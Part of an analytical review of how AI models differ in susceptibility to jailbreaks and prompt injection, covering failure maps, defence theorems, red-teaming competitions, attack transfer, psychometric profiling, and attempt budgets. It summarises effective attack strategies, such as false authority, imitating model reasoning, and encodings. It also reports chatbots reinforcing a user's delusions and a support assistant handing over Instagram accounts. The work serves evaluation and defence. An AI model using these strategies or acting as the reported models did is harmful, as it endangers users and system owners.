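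GPT-5-Mini may really be much more robust than the other two models. On this reading of the score, it never gave a response that both judges firmly called harmful. But the count of zero failing cells depends heavily on the threshold. The mean score was 0.472 and no cell exceeded 0.50, so at least 72% of the cells must have scored above 0.40 and would count as failing if the threshold were set there.

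It is also odd that the search filled about twice as many cells for GPT-5-Mini as for GPT-OSS-20B, because a prompt's position depends on the prompt and not on the target model. One possible reason is the "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05. If a prompt needs at least that score to enter an empty cell, the map leaves out the regions where the model is safest. GPT-OSS-20B's failing share of 64.3% of filled cells would then make it look weaker than it is. Its failing cells are 23% of all 625 cells.

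Munshi and colleagues chose the two axes by hand and acknowledge that two dimensions lose information. GPT-5-Mini, one of the three targets, then scored where each prompt lies on the axes and helped to vary the prompts. It therefore helped to build the test for all three targets.

The paper's most striking pattern is the horizontal bands in all three maps, where the score changes abruptly at particular levels of claimed authority. Munshi and colleagues suggest that models recognise authority at discrete thresholds. But a scorer that assigns certain numbers more often than others could also produce bands, because the remaining rows would receive fewer prompts and so fewer chances at a high score.

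A smaller test in the same paper gives some support to this second explanation. Of the 28 cells that failed in all five additional models, the twelve with the highest average scores lie on only five of the 25 levels of each axis. Having people place a sample of the prompts on the axes would help show which explanation is right.

Trying many prompts per cell also inflates the count of failing cells. Llama-3-8B's map had about 38 iterations for each filled cell, so a cell where only 2% of prompts succeed would have about a 54% chance of counting as failing. Taking the highest of ten harm ratings makes it more likely that a judge's false alarm will cause a cell to count as failing.

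Maps can also vary considerably between runs. In the smaller test, with three runs per model and 3,000 queries per run, the number of failing cells (± standard deviation) was 146 ± 77 for Mistral Large 3, 128 ± 84 for Llama 4 Maverick, and 95 ± 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The variation for Mistral and Llama is too large to tell which has more failing cells. The table for the three main maps doesn't include standard deviations, but the gap between Llama-3-8B and GPT-5-Mini is probably too large to be due to chance.

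### Can a filter remove a failing region?

Munshi and colleagues also claim that continuous defences in front of a model can shrink and shift its failing regions but can't erase them without harming ordinary use. They rely on a proof from a related paper by Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*. The proof concerns a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it, and it needs four assumptions:

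- Harm scores are continuous, so that a small enough change to a prompt makes only a small change to its score.
- The defence is continuous in the same sense, so it never makes a sudden jump between similar prompts.
- The defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- The space of prompts is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall apart into separate pieces.

When prompts change gradually from safe to unsafe, their score starts below the threshold and ends above it, so it must equal the threshold at some point. Every prompt before the first such point is safe, so the defence leaves those prompts unchanged. Because the defence is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at that point unchanged. That prompt still scores exactly at the threshold, so the defence has not made every prompt safe.

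This shows only that a borderline prompt survives, which may be harmless in practice. Bhatt and colleagues themselves advise developers to set the threshold where borderline behaviour is benign. For a whole region to stay unsafe, the score has to rise from the boundary faster than the defence can pull it down. Their condition is

G > ℓ(K + 1),

where G is the slope of the score at the boundary, K is the most by which the defence can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes along the defence's own moves.

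The test in *Manifold of Failure* does little to support the theory. Munshi and colleagues put three defences in front of Llama-3-8B and found no violations of a related bound, under which the score after the defence is at least 0.5 − L·K·d. Here L is the steepest slope on the map and d is the prompt's distance from the safe region. They estimate L at 6.75 and K at 13 or more, so L·K is at least 88. Neighbouring cells are 0.04 apart, so even one cell away from the safe region the bound is about −3. Since scores can't go below 0, no result could have violated it.

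Their figures also don't show that the condition for a lasting unsafe region holds. They define G, which they put at 0.375, as a height above the threshold, but in the proof it is a slope. Even with G at 0.375, the condition would hold only if ℓ were below 0.03, on a map whose slopes reach 6.75.

One of the three defences, a "constitutional" rewriter, worked better than the paper's headline figures suggest. It lowered the share of filled cells that failed only from 93.9% to 91.5%, but coverage fell from 63.0% to 18.7%, so the number of failing cells dropped from 370 to about 107. Only 27.3% of the cells that had failed before still did. Some of the others had no stored prompt after the defence, so the map can't show whether they had become safe or the search had missed them.

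Bhatt and colleagues ran further tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, for which 66 of 82 filled cells were unsafe. They simulated defences by moving points around on the map, without rewriting any prompts. One smooth defence moved points almost sideways, so it barely lowered their scores, and 68 cells were unsafe afterwards. The theorem had predicted three of those. They also simulated discontinuous defences, which could make points jump. With a reach of one cell, these left 55 unsafe cells, and with a reach of eight, they left none.

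The threshold can determine whether the theorem applies. At 0.50 it does not apply to GPT-5-Mini, because no cell scores above that. In a small new run on the same model, Bhatt and colleagues used a threshold of 0.30 and counted seven of 14 filled cells as unsafe, so the theorem did apply.

The theorem covers only continuous safeguards, and many real ones are not continuous. A classifier that blocks prompts, for example, will pass one prompt and stop a nearly identical one if their scores fall on opposite sides of its cutoff. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters and human review. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, which broke most of 12 published defences, are much better evidence that defences fail in practice.

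Text is also discrete, so the path of gradually changing prompts is an idealisation. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues separately prove that a defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all the others safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every blocked prompt with a harmless message does this by design. The model behind it then receives no sign of an attack, so any logging of attacks has to happen before the filter acts.

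## How do models differ in what breaks them?

Suppose model A fails 30% of the time under flattery and 5% under pressure, while model B has the reverse rates. Both average 17.5% across the two tactics, yet they need different tests. A tester who tried only flattery would find that A fails six times as often as B, and one who tried only pressure would find the opposite. Each model's overall failure rate also depends on how often attackers use each tactic. If 80% of real attacks used flattery and the rest used pressure, A would fail 25% of the time and B 10%.

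Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of the attack family depends on the model. It differs from one model being weaker overall. If model C failed 20% of the time under flattery and 10% under pressure, and model D failed 40% and 30%, D would be 20 points weaker in both families. Either test would then rank the two models correctly. There is still an interaction if the rates are compared as ratios, because C's failure rate is twice as high under flattery as under pressure, while D's is only a third higher. The reversal between A and B is more useful to a tester because no change of scale can remove it.

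Interactions also take more data to establish. A's gap between the two families is 25 points and B's is −25, so the interaction is 50 points. The margin of error on the interaction is twice the margin on the difference between the two averages, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many attempts.

Real models show both kinds of difference. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured several types of prompt injection against five models and found that the models differed most in their overall rate of failure. Three open-weight models had mean attack success rates of 84% to 90%, GPT-4o had 55.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 had 10.7%. The open-weight models failed at high rates under almost every type of injection, so a profile adds little to their mean scores, much as the grid map of Llama-3-8B had few safe areas to distinguish. Claude Sonnet 5 failed 5% of the time or less under four types,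 but its mean is about twice that, so its failures must be concentrated in the other types. A test limited to the four types it resisted would have made it look almost immune.

### Two public competitions

Public competitions provide the largest comparisons of models under attack by people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the security firm Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several developers. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk that was not allowed to reveal other patients' records. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and participants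 got every model to produce every targeted behaviour.

The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that attack success rates ranged from 1.5% to 6.7% across models and were lowest for Anthropic's Claude models. The paper warns that the rate for OpenAI's o3 may be too high because o3 was added late, after participants had practiced for weeks.

Instructions hidden in outside material worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The paper reports an average of 12.7% across the two, which is higher than the rate for any single model, so these figures must have been calculated on a different basis and can't be compared with the rates for individual models. Some successes were also spurious, because participants had satisfied the automated judge without causing the violation it was meant to detect.

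The differences between models also shrank quickly with repeated attempts. The organisers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attack per behaviour succeeded for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behaviour succeeded for nearly all of them on most models. Against an attacker with a good collection of attacks, most of these models therefore differed mainly in how many attempts it took to break them.

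Gray Swan then ran a second competition limited to indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 of 37 behaviours and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate, so it probably doesn't explain the spread.

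This second competition gives better evidence of interactions. It had three settings: agents that call software tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Most models failed most often when calling tools, but Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most often when operating a computer, at 16.2% against 8.9% for tools. The paper's text describes Claude Opus 4.5 as the only exception to the general pattern, but by the paper's figures Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much clearer one. Claude's rates were 1.1% for computer use and 0.6% for tools, and this difference is based on a few dozen successful attacks, because only 0.5% of 12,000 attempts succeeded.

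Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attacks into 27 strategies. Imitating the model's own reasoning worked against every model family. Imitating technical formatting was relatively effective against both OpenAI and Anthropic models, while the open-weight models were more susceptible to strategies that ranked lower overall. The researchers cautiously suggest that model families may have their own weak points. But participants chose their strategies freely, and a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes, so a family's apparent weak point may partly reflect the methods its most successful attackers preferred.

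Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attack transfers if it was developed against one model and also works on another. If every attack transferred to every model, testers could use one list of attacks for all models and wouldn't need profiles. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the Gray Swan results, Zou (2025) said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

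Attacks transfer mostly from more robust models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked between 25% and 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but never on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government centre that helped analyse the data, also notes this asymmetry.

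Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation may be that attacks differ in strength and models differ in robustness. An attack that gets past the most robust model is then probably strong enough to get past most others, which would produce the one-way pattern even if no model had a weak point of its own. The asymmetry is therefore evidence that some models are weaker overall, but only weak evidence about interactions between particular attacks and particular models.

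In the 2025 competition, attacks transferred well between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. This suggests that a developer's training methods leave some of the same weaknesses in successive models, and that a profile of one version is a reasonable starting point for testing the next.

Some weaknesses are shared across models. The largest group of nearly identical attacks in the second competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A low transfer rate also doesn't prove that a model is safe. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that some recent Gemini and Claude models fail on less than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition, but that adaptive attackers can still break the most robust models.

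### Does capability protect a model?

In both competitions, a model's capability was only weakly related to how well it resisted attack. In 2025 GPT-4.5 was not proportionally more robust than GPT-4o, although the paper describes it as ten times larger. Similarly, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on a test of graduate-level science questions. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong protective effect or with none.

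Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found a much stronger relation. They had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, with 29 targets and four automated methods. They removed the attacking models' safety training so that these models would not refuse. They measured success as the share of 50 harmful behaviours that an attacker obtained in up to 25 attempts. They measured capability as the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

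More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets failed less often. What predicted success for a given pair was the gap between the two. Panfilov and colleagues define it as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), a transformation that stretches out differences close to 0 and 1. They then fit a straight line for each target,

logit(success rate) = k·δ + b.

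The median line across most targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. On that line, an attacker that scores 62%, about as high as the best in the study, would succeed on 68% of behaviours against a target that scores 40%, 31% against a target that also scores 62%, and 9% against a target that scores 80%.

The four earliest Llama models in the study were much more robust than their capability scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavier safety training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Capability is therefore only a rough guide to robustness, and a developer can make a model much more robust than its capability would predict.

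The results of the competitions and Panfilov's pairing study conflict less than they seem to. Panfilov's targets ranged from a one-billion-parameter model to o3, whereas the competitions involved mostly leading models, and a relation with capability is harder to see over a narrow range. The pairing study also tested jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. A more capable model may be better at recognising harmful requests from its user without being better at distinguishing the user's instructions from those in a document.

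The study uses the same line to forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models surpass them. This is its most speculative result, because it represents a human attacker by a test score of 89.8%, and nobody has shown that exam performance measures a person's skill at breaking models. The forecast also assumes that current automated methods will remain representative of attacks in general.

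Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacking model's average success correlated more strongly with its scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, which in their grouping include psychology, philosophy and health, than with its scores in science and engineering. They speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight, but say that the correlation doesn't establish a cause and that multiple-choice questions don't measure persuasiveness directly. In their conclusion they are less careful and write that such skills "drive attack strength". The difference between subjects is weak evidence, because all the correlations were high, as models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The finding also doesn't show that the targets have human-like weaknesses, since an attacker that knows more psychology may write better attacks for many reasons.

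Of the four methods, PAIR and a related method called TAP did better overall, but Crescendo, which escalates over a conversation, and PAP, which uses persuasion tactics, did better against the more robust targets. A tester who chose a method by its average performance would have missed the ones that worked better on those targets.

### The cost of breaking a model

Models differ in how much work an attacker must do to find an attack that works, which success rates don't measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the costs differed by more than a factor of 100. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to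 break.

For the two strongest models, $14,000 is a lower bound that depends on the attacks FAR.AI tried. A new method can suddenly reduce the cost. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An estimate of effort is therefore valid for the methods available at the time, and a gap between two models can close even if neither model changes.

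### Five models in one delusional conversation

Models can also differ in how they respond to a user who isn't attacking them. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) studied how five models treat a user with delusional beliefs, and whether a long conversation makes the models more likely to reinforce those beliefs.

A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. The conversation lasted 116 turns, counting both sides. By the end, the chatbot had adopted a name, claimed to be conscious and joined Lee in recording evidence for his theory. Nicholls and colleagues then gave this transcript to each of the five models as if it were the model's own conversation, and added a test prompt, such as one in which Lee proposed to stop his psychiatric medication.

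Each model received 16 test prompts. It received 12 of them at three stages: with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. It received the other four only after the full history. Raters who didn't know which model had written a response scored it from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as referring Lee to outside help.

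| Model | Mean risk | Mean safety | Significant changes as the history grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose, safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Risk fell slightly, safety rose |

The same history made some models less safe and others safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. It denied having emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but claimed to be an emerging mind after the full history. Grok 4.1 Fast had less room to get worse because it already scored 1.65 with no history. A tester who used only single messages would have seen a moderate gap between GPT-4o and the two safest models and missed most of the risk.

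Nicholls and colleagues tested each model separately instead of directly testing whether the effect of history differed between models. Separate tests can mislead when one model's change is barely significant and another's narrowly misses significance. But GPT-4o's safety scores moved significantly in one direction and those of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant in the other, so the difference between models is credible. The raters knew how much history preceded each response, which could have biased their scores, but they didn't know which model wrote the response, so this bias is unlikely to have produced opposite trends.

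The main limitation is that the study used one conversation, one simulated user and usually one response per prompt. The researchers regenerated responses for two of the 200 combinations five times each, and the answers were largely consistent. The conversation also became more extreme as it got longer, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

A model may also respond differently to replies inherited from another chatbot than to its own. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) instead sent a fixed script of 30 messages, one per day, to 15 models, so each model built up a history of its own replies. It groups the models' behaviour into four trajectories, which again suggests that models don't all drift in the same way. *SimAI* (2026), which uses a different method to simulate vulnerable users, also found Claude Opus 4.5 safer than Gemini 3 Pro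 and GPT-4o. It rated GPT-4o riskier than Gemini 3 Pro, whereas Nicholls and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Agreement across methods makes Claude's advantage over the other two more believable, but both studies simulated their users, and neither shows how often the models harm real people.

### How long a difference lasts

Model rankings seem fairly stable over a few weeks. Dziemian and colleagues found that the order of the models barely changed during their competition. Over longer periods the evidence is mixed. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude models in both competitions, which suggests that the robustness of a developer's models can persist for months. But robustness can also change between versions. On the same set of attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed 16% of the time.

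Part of that improvement comes from how the test was built, because the set included attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro. This effect is limited. The organisers took at most nine attacks per behaviour from each model, so no more than 369 of the 2,679 attacks had been developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed on about 36% of the rest, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's rate.

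Other updates changed much less. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relays results from an Anthropic test in which an attacker had up to 15 attempts. The success rate was 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester therefore has to repeat at least part of an old profile to find out whether it still holds. Nicholls and colleagues point out that providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, so a profile may be out of date even if the model's name hasn't changed.

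Before attributing a changed result to a new model version, a tester needs to know how much results vary when only the test changes. In Anthropic's test, the three GPT-5.6 models ranked Sol, Terra, Luna from most to least robust, with rates of 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% (lower is more robust). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average rates from OpenAI's test of indirect injections that reverse this order, with 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The gaps in OpenAI's test are small, and the two companies used different attackers and scenarios, so each result may be correct for its own test. Neither would justify calling one of the three models the most robust in general.

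Absolute rates vary even more. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts in the competition. On a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, it failed 4.7% of the time when attackers had one attempt and 63% of the time when they had 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

### Does the difference belong to the model or the product?

Settings such as reasoning can change how often a model fails, even with the same parameters. In the competition's follow-up tests, Kimi K2 failed on 35% of the attacks when it answered directly and 30% when it reasoned first. In 2025, extra reasoning had helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

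System prompts matter too. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety-oriented system prompt, taken from Llama 2, while Nicholls and colleagues used none. Their results may not apply to a company's chatbot that runs the same model with quite different instructions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a fixed safety prompt as one of its test conditions, and this kind of comparison is needed to separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

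An outer filter can change which family of attacks succeeds most often, as well as how often attacks succeed overall. Suppose the company that sells model A adds a filter that stops 90% of the flattery attacks that would have succeeded and none of the pressure attacks. The model itself still fails 30% of the time under flattery and 5% under pressure, but the product now fails 3% and 5% of the time, so it is most vulnerable to pressure. A customer should therefore prepare for pressure attacks, but the developer's model remains most vulnerable to flattery wherever it runs without the filter.

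Outside testers usually can't switch such a filter off, so any difference they find in which attacks break two commercial chatbots is a difference between the products as configured on the day of the test.

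## How do testers build and use a profile?

Most testers can make only a limited number of attempts, and a profile helps them decide which ones to make. Red teamers were already profiling models in 2022, mostly by intuition and with few written records. Mindgard and others have since published schemes intended to make the practice systematic.

### What red teamers say about their work

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The participants included research scientists, a penetration tester, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. The models are now obsolete, but the interviews show how people choose an attack, which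 can't be learned from success rates.

The testers mostly guessed. One participant described much of the skill as making snap judgments about which techniques would work. Another compared the techniques to a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents rather than a toolbox, because people know what a tool does. Participants most often described the model itself as a fortress with walls and guards to get past, although one wrote prompts as if for a diligent person with a high-school education who couldn't ask questions.

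Inie and colleagues sorted the methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Persuasion and manipulation are only one of the 12 strategies, although claims of authority and a tone of urgency also appear under others. The rest include encoding the request, setting it in a fictional world, and regenerating the reply until an attempt succeeds.

Participants saw developers block attacks from week to week. Inie and colleagues note that specific techniques became outdated sooner than the strategies behind them. This fits Timm and colleagues' expectation that mechanisms outlast wording.

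One participant described something close to a profile, a spreadsheet with 10 to 20 adversarial approaches along one axis and sensitive attributes, such as race, gender and age, along the other. Testing every combination would show whether the model was more likely to fail on one attribute than on another. This is the same idea as the grids in a quality-diversity search, except that a person fills in the cells. With 20 approaches and the seven attributes this participant listed, the spreadsheet would have 140 cells, so 1,000 attempts would allow only about seven per cell.

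Most participants had no organised way of recording their prompts or the results, though many thought they should have one. Without records of failed attempts, testers can't calculate how often attempts succeed. One participant couldn't recall ever failing to make a model misbehave, so testing only whether a model could be broken would not have distinguished one model from another.

Another participant objected to how some people calculated rates. These people found a prompt that produced toxic output, regenerated the reply 100 times, got toxic output 12 times and called the model "12% toxic". That figure describes a single prompt, which they had chosen because it had already produced toxic output.

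### Mindgard's scheme

Mindgard's *Modern AI Red Teaming*, published in January 2026, summarises a talk by the security researcher Aaron Portnoy. It divides the risk from an AI system into three parts: how often a risky behaviour occurs ("probabilities"), how much damage it causes ("vulnerabilities"), and how easily an attacker can steer the system towards it ("psychometrics"). Psychometrics ordinarily means the measurement of people's mental traits and abilities.

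The part on probabilities concerns repeated attempts. Mindgard points out that if a dangerous action occurs 1% of the time, an attacker will keep trying until it happens. The part on vulnerabilities concerns ordinary software flaws, such as access tokens with too many privileges. An AI agent gives attackers many more ways to reach those flaws, because any text it reads may influence what it does. In one of Portnoy's examples, an attacker could use an agent's web-fetching tool to attack a company's internal systems.

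For psychometrics, Mindgard proposes that testers measure six dimensions: deference to authority, sensitivity to urgency, helpfulness bias, risk tolerance, policy adherence and "verification appetite", which presumably means how readily a model checks a claim before acting on it. It also lists five patterns of failure:

- Verification collapse: the model stops checking its assumptions.
- Boundary drift: the scope of what it will do expands step by step.
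- Authority mis-weighting: certain phrasing overrides its safeguards.
- Action inflation: an agent takes unnecessary or overly broad actions.
- Disclosure creep: it gradually reveals sensitive information.

Mindgard argues that businesses often make their own systems easier to manipulate. A business may instruct the model in its system prompt to take initiative or assume good intent, and attackers then look for requests that fit those instructions. A tester can check this by running the same attacks with and without the instruction.

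A Mindgard executive told The Verge in May 2026 that the firm profiles models as interrogators profile suspects. Like an interrogator, the tester first learns what a target responds to and then applies pressure there. But unlike an interrogator, whose single suspect remembers earlier sessions, a tester can usually start again from an identical copy of the model as many times as the budget allows, and so can count successes and failures under controlled conditions.

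*Modern AI Red Teaming* contains no such counts. It gives no success rate for any of the six dimensions or five patterns, describes no control condition, and doesn't compare the scheme with any other way of choosing attacks. Portnoy's most specific psychometric example is a system prompt whose wording and capitalisation changed how an agent interpreted its rules. Mindgard doesn't report how many times the testers tried each version, so a reader can't tell how much of the change was due to chance.

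### From a trait to a rate

To measure deference to authority, a tester could send a model the same 200 requests in two versions, one plain and one with a claim of authority. Suppose model E fails on 5% of the plain requests and 25% of those with the claim, while model F fails on 24% and 25%. The claim raises E's failure rate by 20 points and F's by only one. A tester who ran only the second version would miss this difference and conclude that both models defer to authority equally. E's developer should work on how the model handles unverified claims. F has a more basic problem with refusals, since it fails almost as often without the claim.

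Real results can also mislead without a baseline. PsyPost describes an experiment in which models complied with dangerous requests 51.3% of the time when the user applied a persuasion principle and 35.3% of the time when the user did not. A reader who saw only the first figure might credit persuasion with all of the compliance, although about two thirds of it would have happened anyway.

The plain version isn't a perfect control, because adding a claim of authority also makes a request longer and changes its style. A third version with an irrelevant sentence as long as the claim would help separate the effect of the claim from that of the extra text.

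Some of Mindgard's dimensions are harder to test this way. Policy adherence is close to being the outcome itself, because breaking policy under attack is poor adherence by definition. A low score would therefore restate the failure rather than help predict it. Deference to authority and sensitivity to urgency are better candidates, because a tester can add or remove authority or urgency while keeping the request the same.

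### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case

Mindgard has also publicised a case in which its testers got Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced, to produce material it was trained to refuse. The firm also criticised the model's ability to end conversations. Ending a conversation can stop an attack that builds up over many turns, but it is a weak protection if the user can open a new one.

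The case shows that the failure is possible, and a developer can learn from even one example, but one example can't show how likely the failure is. TheZvi's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* discusses Anthropic's tests of that model in conversations of up to 15 turns. In most risk areas it failed less than 5% of the time, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had failed 20 to 40% of the time in many of them. These figures come from the developer, but they do measure how often the models failed.

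Mindgard's success is consistent with them. If a model failed in 5% of conversations, a team that held 20 independent conversations would have a 64% chance of at least one success. The case could also reflect a weakness that Anthropic's tests were too short to find. TheZvi worries that 15 turns are not enough, because the cases that reach the press tend to involve much longer conversations. Mindgard could help decide between these explanations by reporting how many conversations its testers held, how long they were, and how often the same approach failed.

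Mindgard sells automated red teaming and raised US$30 million in a funding round that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered in August. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* promotes the firm's platform as the first to exploit a "psycho-technical attack surface". Mindgard benefits commercially when customers believe that this weakness is real and widespread, which is a reason to want independent measurements but doesn't make its claims false. According to SiliconANGLE, Mindgard says it has publicly disclosed more than 150 high-impact vulnerabilities. If that count is right, the firm is good at finding flaws, but the count doesn't show that it found them through psychometric profiling.

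### How to spend 1,000 attempts

Suppose a tester has 1,000 attempts and five attack families: false authority, role play, flattery, urgency and unusual encodings. The tester starts with a pilot of 40 attempts per family, using a different prompt each time, and has 800 attempts left. The pilot gives these results:

| Attack family | Failures in 40 pilot attempts | Further attempts | Total attempts |
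|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 8 | 310 | 350 |
| Role play | 4 | 310 | 350 |
| Flattery | 1 | 60 | 100 |
| Urgency | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Unusual encodings | 0 | 60 | 100 |

The tester gives 250 of the remaining attempts to each of the two families that look weak and spreads the other 300 evenly over all five families, 60 each. The extra attempts make the estimates for the weak families much more precise. Eight failures in 40 attempts give a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 35%, while the same rate over 350 attempts, the new total for each weak family, gives about 16% to 25%.

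It may seem wasteful to spend 120 more attempts on urgency and encodings, which produced no failures at all. But a run of 40 attempts without a failure is weak evidence that a family is harmless. If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^40. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%.

The pilot therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a true rate as high as about 7%. For n attempts, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, which here gives 7.5%.

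Judge errors can raise the upper limit on the failure rate. If the judge misses 23.6% of failures, as the automated judging of Timm and colleagues did, the true rate could still be about 9% even when a pilot has no flagged responses. Reusing the same few prompts would also weaken the evidence.

Suppose the true rates are 20% for false authority, 10% for role play, 2% for flattery, 0% for urgency and 5% for unusual encodings. The encodings are then a real weakness, and a pilot of 40 has about a 13% chance of missing it completely. The tester's options for the remaining 800 attempts compare as follows:

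| Use of the remaining 800 attempts | Expected failures found | Chance of at least one failure with encodings |
|---|---|---|
| 160 on each family | 59 | Over 99% |
| 310 on each weak family, 60 on each of the others | 97 | 95% |
| 400 on each weak family, none on the others | 120 | 0% |

A tester who drops the apparently safe families will find the most failures but will certainly miss the weakness to encodings. A tester who keeps the reserve will find about 23 fewer failures but have a 95% chance of noticing that weakness. An attacker who made 100 attempts with encodings, each with a 5% chance of success, would almost certainly succeed at least once, so the reserve is usually worth keeping.

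The best split also depends on what the tester wants. A developer who needs many examples of failure to train against should concentrate on the weak families. A customer who wants to know whether any family is dangerous is better off with a nearly even split, because 200 attempts without a failure would reduce the upper limit on a family's failure rate from about 7% to 1.5%. With the reserve, the limit is about 3% for a family that still has no failures after 100 attempts.

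The overall failure rate depends on how the tester divides attempts among families, so the report should give a rate for each family. The same model would fail in about 11% of all 1,000 attempts under the plan with a reserve, but in about 7% under an even split.

The pilot also tends to overstate the rate for whichever family scores highest. If all five families had a true rate of 10%, the highest of the five pilot rates would average about 16% by chance. To avoid this bias, the tester can use the pilot only to choose which families to test further, and estimate each rate from the later attempts alone.

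Profiles with more categories require many more test attempts. *The Silicon Psyche* (2026) converts a taxonomy of 100 indicators of psychological vulnerability in people into test scenarios for language models. It reports preliminary results on seven model families, including weaknesses to authority and time pressure. If a tester divided 1,000 attempts evenly among the 100 indicators, each would get ten, and a model that never failed in those ten could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% for every indicator would take about 30,000 attempts per model, even if the model never failed.

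This arithmetic doesn't depend on why a model fails. A tester could rename "false authority" as "deference to authority", or replace the name with a number, and the best way to divide the budget would be the same.

### When attackers only have to ask

The budget above treats every failure as equally bad, but the harm depends on what the system can do. In March 2026 Meta announced an AI assistant to help people with problems on their Facebook and Instagram accounts. Hackers used it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* reports that the hackers claimed they had asked the assistant to change the email address on a target's account.

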